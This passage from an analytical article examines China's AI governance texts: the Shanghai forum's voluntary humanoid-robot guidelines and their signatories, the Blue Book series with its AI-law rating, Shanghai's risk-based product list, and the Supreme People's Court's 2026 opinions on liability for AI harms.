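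So there may be four or five breaches, and the patient still has no claim for money under the guidelines. Suppose the treatment costs 200,000 yuan, the developer blames poor maintenance, and the nursing home blames the software. The guidelines do not set compensation, specify who has to prove what, or provide a rule for dividing the blame. They also do not require anyone to keep records of the robot's decisions or show them to the patient. The forum's 2019 Guidelines, with their rules on fault and insurance, offered an injured person more, which is odd given that the later text covers machines that can break bones.

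The patient would have to sue under ordinary law. The Supreme People's Court has since issued guidelines that make liability for AI depend on fault, as the law professor Shen Weixing explained in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). The forum's text might help the patient indirectly. A judge deciding whether the developer was careless could consider the industry's own recommendations, which include a remote stop, but would be free to ignore them.

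### Signatories and legal force

Under Article 29, the Rule of Law Forum publishes the guidelines and revises them. Article 30 opens them for signature to institutions anywhere in the world that research, make, use or govern humanoid robots, and signatories apply them voluntarily. Five bodies signed first:

- the Shanghai Law Society
- the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association
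- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Standardization Technical Committee
- the Shanghai Court Digital Economy Judicial Research and Practice (Jiading) Base

Signing has few consequences. The guidelines don't provide for inspecting signatories, handling complaints or expelling a member that ignores the rules. The court-linked research base gives the list of signatories some authority, but its signature does not bind any judge.

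The innovation centre is the only one of the five known to build humanoid robots. Two days before the forum, it released Qinglong, a full-size humanoid with an open-source design, China Electronics News reported. This is a problem for Article 22, because if another company builds a robot from the design, the centre has no connection to it and cannot stop it remotely. The guidelines do not define "developer", so it is unclear whether the duty passes to that company. Tesla and the Shenzhen company Leju, which both showed humanoids at the conference, were not among the first signatories.

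Some press reports made the guidelines sound much stronger than they are. Firstpost's *China publishes the first set of regulations* (2024) said manufacturers "are required" to set up risk warnings and emergency systems. IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* correctly called the text "guidelines" in its headline, but then wrote that companies "must" train users, and it left the innovation centre off the list of signatories. OODA Loop (2024) used "should". All three reports assigned user training to manufacturers or developers, but Article 18 only asks users to get training, and Article 27 does not name anyone to provide it.

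The claim that these were the first such rules also needs qualification. China Electronics News made the narrower claim that the text was the industry's first governance document on humanoid robots "issued for open signature".

### Voluntary rules in a young industry

There was a reasonable case for voluntary rules in 2024. The industry had few measures on which to base a binding safety law, and few people had encountered humanoid robots, so legislators writing detailed rules would have been guessing. Yang Ming, chairman of a Harbin company that makes drives for robot joints, told China Electronics News that these parts had no clear performance measures or standards, so it was hard to tell good products from bad ones. Yang added that humanoids still walked slowly and that short battery life was keeping them out of homes.

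Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024) argue more generally, in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, that AI risks spread quickly and are hard to predict, so legislation alone is too rigid to manage them. They find that soft law is flexible, leaves room for experiments and lets several kinds of organisation take part, but tends to be loosely drafted, with little authority, weak binding force and no supervision. They want to keep soft law and support it with legislation, better drafting procedures and some means of enforcement. The Humanoid Robot Guidelines have most of these weaknesses, and the mismatch in Article 22 is an example of loose drafting.

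The argument for learning through experiments is also weaker for robots, because their mistakes can injure people. Gong Ke, a member of the national committee on AI ethics, pointed out in Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026) that a company may be able to reverse a software error, but a robot's error can be a physical act that nobody can undo.

Voluntary rules also tend to bind the companies that least need them, because a careless developer can decline to sign, save the cost of a remote stop, and sell a cheaper robot. The people at risk, like the spectator in Chengdu, don't choose the robot or its maker.

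Supporters of binding rules do not think such rules have to slow an industry down. Shen compared clear rules to a seat belt that lets technology develop quickly, but the rules Shen was defending spare companies from paying when they are not at fault.

The case for a binding rule seems strongest for Article 22. A reliable way to stop the machine is useful in nearly every kind of robot, and legislators could require one without knowing how the market would develop. It was much less clear in 2024 what a good rule on explainable decisions or emotional dependence would look like, so a voluntary text was a sensible place to start, as long as somebody kept working on it.

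### After the launch

Shi Weidong of the Shanghai Law Society promised this further work, saying that other professional bodies could sign and that the society would regularly publish improvements in preparation for a standardised legal text. In March 2025 新民周刊 still described the guidelines as the first of their kind open for signature and mentioned no new signatories. As of December 2026 there is no record of a sixth signatory, a revised version or the safety report promised in Article 26. The society may have published something on its own channels that the press missed, but a global safety report is supposed to inform the public, so the lack of coverage makes this less likely.

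Shanghai did not build on the guidelines in its industrial policy either. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025), which runs to July 2028, does not mention them. "Embodied intelligence" means AI that controls a physical body. The plan supports nursing robots and household robots that offer "emotional companionship", with subsidies of up to 10 million yuan per project. The city also promises a framework for assessing safety risks, but the plan does not cover emotional dependence.

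Other bodies have meanwhile taken up several of the same subjects, without any visible link to the forum:

- **Standards (Article 13).** A committee under the industry ministry released a national framework of standards in early 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six areas, as World Internet Conference (2026) reported. In August the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).
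- **Checks over the robot's whole life (Article 25).** The same committee led work on a platform that follows each robot from development to recycling under its own identity number, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).
- **Global rules (Articles 23 and 28).** At WAIC 2026 a forum on standards began drafting separate guidelines for industrial robots, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) describes.

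The closest successor is a set of national ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots, which the science ministry issued on 30 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), people must be able to pause, adjust or end a robot's operation whenever necessary. This rule avoids the confusion in Article 22. Robots must also be clearly marked as robots.

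The two texts differ most on emotional dependence. Article 27 relies on educating users, while the national text addresses the robot's design. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, developers of robots meant for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess whether users will become attached and find it hard to leave, and should provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. A developer can check a design against that last rule, which is hardly possible with Article 27.

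The national guidelines are soft law too, since the ethics committee offers them to researchers and institutions "for reference", as People's Daily put it. Binding rules on emotional dependence are in separate measures by five government departments, which cover AI services that sustain emotional interaction with users and took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duan Zhichao et al., 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

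## The Blue Books, the rating of AI law and the binding rules made since

Unlike the two sets of guidelines, the Blue Book is a reference work. It covers China and other countries and sets no rules of its own. The first volume, from 2019, covered recent laws and regulations, individual cases and uses of AI in the legal system, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality. Its editors hoped to encourage legal research and new legislation.

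Cui Yadong, the chief editor, proposed the series in early 2019, when he was president and Party secretary of the Shanghai Law Society. The society produces it with two Shanghai law universities and a Tsinghua University research institute in Zhejiang. The heads of those three institutions and Shi Weidong of the society are associate editors.

Blue Book volumes exist for 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the forum's 2024 programme included the launch of another. There is no record of a volume for 2023, 2025 or 2026. Springer published *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2020)* in English in December 2022, the 2021 volume in February 2024 and the 2022 volume in June 2024. The 2022 volume describes the events of 2021, but its English edition appeared a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

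### What the 2022 volume found

The 2022 volume is the latest with a detailed public record. It has about 125 pages on laws and policies, nearly 100 on academic research and only 20 on court cases. The rest includes the society's rating of Chinese AI law, expert interviews, a questionnaire, and special reports on data, algorithms, legal training and the metaverse.

Cui reports in *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)* that Chinese courts received fewer AI cases in 2021 than in 2020, and that the cases were spread more widely across the country. The three regions with the most cases, Jiangsu, Chongqing and Sichuan, had 32.85% of the national total, compared with nearly 80% for the top three in 2020. Courts were also working out how much care the operators of recommendation algorithms must take.

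Cui says cases fell because the epidemic reduced litigation of every kind and new rules had improved conduct in the AI market. There is little evidence for the second reason. The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law in November, which left little time for either to prevent disputes that year.

The English version contains errors that matter in a reference book. It dates the Civil Code's entry into force to 24 January 2021 instead of 1 January. It also describes an American bill on government data in AI as "promulgated", although its footnote links to the text as introduced in the Senate. These may be translation errors, but a lawyer would need to check the originals.

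The book is more useful on the forum's own history. One chapter summarises the views expressed at the 2021 Rule of Law Forum, so the forum met that year, although press reports of it are missing. The 2018 seminar, which Cui treats as the same event under an earlier name, issued an initiative with 14 proposals in four areas: the concept of future law, legal support for AI development, teaching and research, and international cooperation.

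### The score of 83.79

The assessment of Chinese AI law that the Shanghai Law Society published at WAIC in July 2020 gave 2019 an overall score of 83.79, as Zhou reported, presumably out of 100. The score combined six sectors:

- policies and documents
- theory development
- law enforcement
- market scale
- social attention
- the environment of rule of law

The society considered progress "generally good", apart from the lag in legal research. Zhou's report does not give scores for the six sectors or explain how the society measured or weighted them.

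The assessment looks like an early version of what the Blue Book calls the AI Rule of Law Development Index. By the 2022 volume, the editors had reached version 3.0, with subjective as well as objective indicators. After two rounds of revision, a higher score than in an earlier year might only reflect a different formula.

The score of 83.79 is a poor guide to how well the law protects people. Two of the six sectors, market scale and social attention, are not features of the law. If the sectors counted equally, a 12-point rise in the market score would add 2 points to the total, even if legislators had done nothing. The average can also hide a serious weakness. Five sectors at 87 and one at about 68 would produce the same total, and it would matter a great deal whether the weak sector was social attention or law enforcement.

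The society also had an interest in the result, because it was rating a field it helps to build. Liu Xiaohong, who named Shanghai among the leaders in academic research, ran a university there. But the society also criticised legal scholarship, which is its own members' work. That makes the finding on theory more credible than the overall score, although it was also a convenient argument for more research.

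### Shanghai's managed list

Shanghai's 2022 regulation on promoting the AI industry is local legislation, so companies within its scope must comply with it. The Humanoid Robot Guidelines apply only to institutions that choose to adopt them.

According to 看看新闻, the regulation puts high-risk products on a managed list and relies on disclosure in advance and control afterwards for medium- and low-risk ones. This lets a company launch a low-risk product quickly, but if the authorities wrongly rate a product as low-risk, they may discover the problem only after it has hurt somebody.

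The list is for supervising products. National civil law mostly determines who pays after an accident, and a city cannot change that law.

### How the Supreme People's Court allocates liability

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (the "Opinions"), 24 articles on AI disputes. They set out how lower courts are to apply existing laws to AI, since China has no general AI law.

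The Opinions are not a judicial interpretation. A member of the Court's judicial committee called them a "normative document", according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), and *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document*, on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, classes them as policy. Lower courts can hardly ignore guidance from the court that supervises them, but they must still base their judgments on a law such as the Civil Code.

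**The general rule.** Under Article 3, liability depends on fault unless a law expressly provides for liability without fault or for presumed fault. To decide whether somebody was at fault, judges should consider:

- the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, and the possible harm
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

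The aim is to avoid burdening the industry so heavily at an early stage that it stops innovating, People's Daily (2026) reported.

The 2019 Guidelines also took fault as the starting point for liability, but the exceptions in Article 3 make a large difference to victims. Chinese law holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and the Opinions cover how to define an AI product and identify a defect. A patient dropped by a care robot could therefore sue the maker over a defect without showing that anyone had been careless.

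The Personal Information Protection Law contains another exception. A company that infringes people's rights in their personal information must compensate them unless it proves it was not at fault. A job applicant whom software ranked unfairly might use this rule if a court accepts that the ranking infringed those rights.

Article 4 generally requires a person's consent before anyone uses AI to create and publish a recognisable digital likeness of them, or trains a system on their voice to imitate it. Close relatives can sue over the unauthorised use of a dead person's likeness. Victims can ask for an injunction before the damage spreads, and the court can direct it at the AI provider as well as the user, as 刘言 (2026) explained in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*.

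Article 7 limits liability more tightly for content that a model produces by itself. If a chatbot falsely tells users that a teacher has a conviction for theft, for example, the teacher has to notify the provider, giving initial evidence and their real identity. The provider becomes liable under this article if it then fails to act promptly.

But the teacher may hear of the claim only after losing a job over it. If the provider blocks the claim within a day of the notice, Article 7 offers no compensation for the lost job. The teacher could still argue under the general rule that the provider's safeguards were inadequate, but would have to prove it. Chinese courts had already reached different results in such disputes. People's Court Daily mentions one judgment that cleared a provider and another that held one liable for an accusation its AI had invented.

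If a user deliberately prompts the model to produce the falsehood, the user is liable. The provider can share that liability if it ignores a notice.

Some driver-assistance systems switch off a second before a collision and return control to the driver, so the carmaker can argue that the driver was responsible (刘曦 2026, *“临危甩锅”成历史*). Under the Opinions, if a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause the damage, the victim can claim from both the driver and the maker or seller.

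The Opinions base this on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, among other provisions, according to 央视新闻's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026). Under that article, each party pays its own share, or an equal share if the court cannot determine how much each contributed. Leaving insurance aside, if the damage is 300,000 yuan and the driver is 60% responsible, the driver owes 180,000 and the maker 120,000. If the court cannot determine the shares, each owes 150,000. If the driver has no money, the victim could lose part of the compensation.

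The victim also has to prove a defect, and a last-second handover may or may not count as one. 刘曦's headline is therefore premature in calling this kind of blame-shifting "history". Courts can at least require makers, sellers and operators to provide complete driving records. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher, had suggested going further by placing more of the burden of proof on whichever side has more information.

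The legislature is considering a stronger rule for fully automated driving. A draft revision of the road traffic law, submitted for first reading on 25 August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the self-driving system is on. The draft would still treat cars with only driver assistance as ordinary cars. In a criminal case published in February 2026, the Court had already confirmed that a person using driver assistance is still the driver.

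Nobody can escape liability for copyright infringement by saying that an AI generated the content. Responsibility depends on each party's control over the output and its duty of care, including who supplied the training data, what precautions each party took and who profited.

The rules on evidence help rights holders. A rights holder must first show that the AI produced the content and that the content is substantially similar to their work. A developer who denies infringement must then provide evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model operates. This division is sensible because outsiders have no access to that information.

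The Court left open whether AI-generated works can have copyright and whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. Li Jian, who heads the Court's intellectual property division, said those consulted were deeply divided. The 2019 Guidelines had proposed copyright for AI-generated works that qualify, but seven years later the Court still considered the matter too unsettled for a rule. In the meantime, it plans to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers to judges' questions.

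A court may find an open-source developer not liable for infringement if the developer provides the code free of charge and openly describes its functions and safety risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026).

### Has the forum influenced the law?

The Blue Book has received the clearest official recognition. Cui, its editor, writes in the preface that Shanghai listed it in 2019 as one of "seven actions" in a plan to make the city a leading centre for AI. This account suggests that the city wanted a survey of AI law, not that it adopted the forum's proposals as rules.

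No known law or judgment cites the 2019 Guidelines or the Humanoid Robot Guidelines. The Supreme People's Court lists eight laws as the basis for its Opinions, but none of the forum's documents. People's Court Daily does not mention them either in its description of the drafting. For the drafting, a group formed in 2025 studied policy documents, Chinese cases, questions from judges and foreign practice, and consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments.

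The Court quoted Xi Jinping's WAIC 2026 speech when it presented the Opinions. This shows the conference's political importance, but the speech was not part of the Rule of Law Forum.

The similarities in content have simpler explanations. China's 2009 tort law made fault the general basis of liability ten years before the 2019 Guidelines did so for AI, and the Civil Code kept that principle. Shanghai's risk categories had a precedent abroad in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to grade AI systems by risk.

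The forum may still have influenced the rules informally. A vice-president of the Supreme People's Court was on its 2024 programme, and the scholars whom the drafters consulted may have included people from the forum. Judges could have picked up an idea there without citing a document. Showing this would require drafting records or a participant's account linking a particular proposal to a particular rule, and no such evidence is known.
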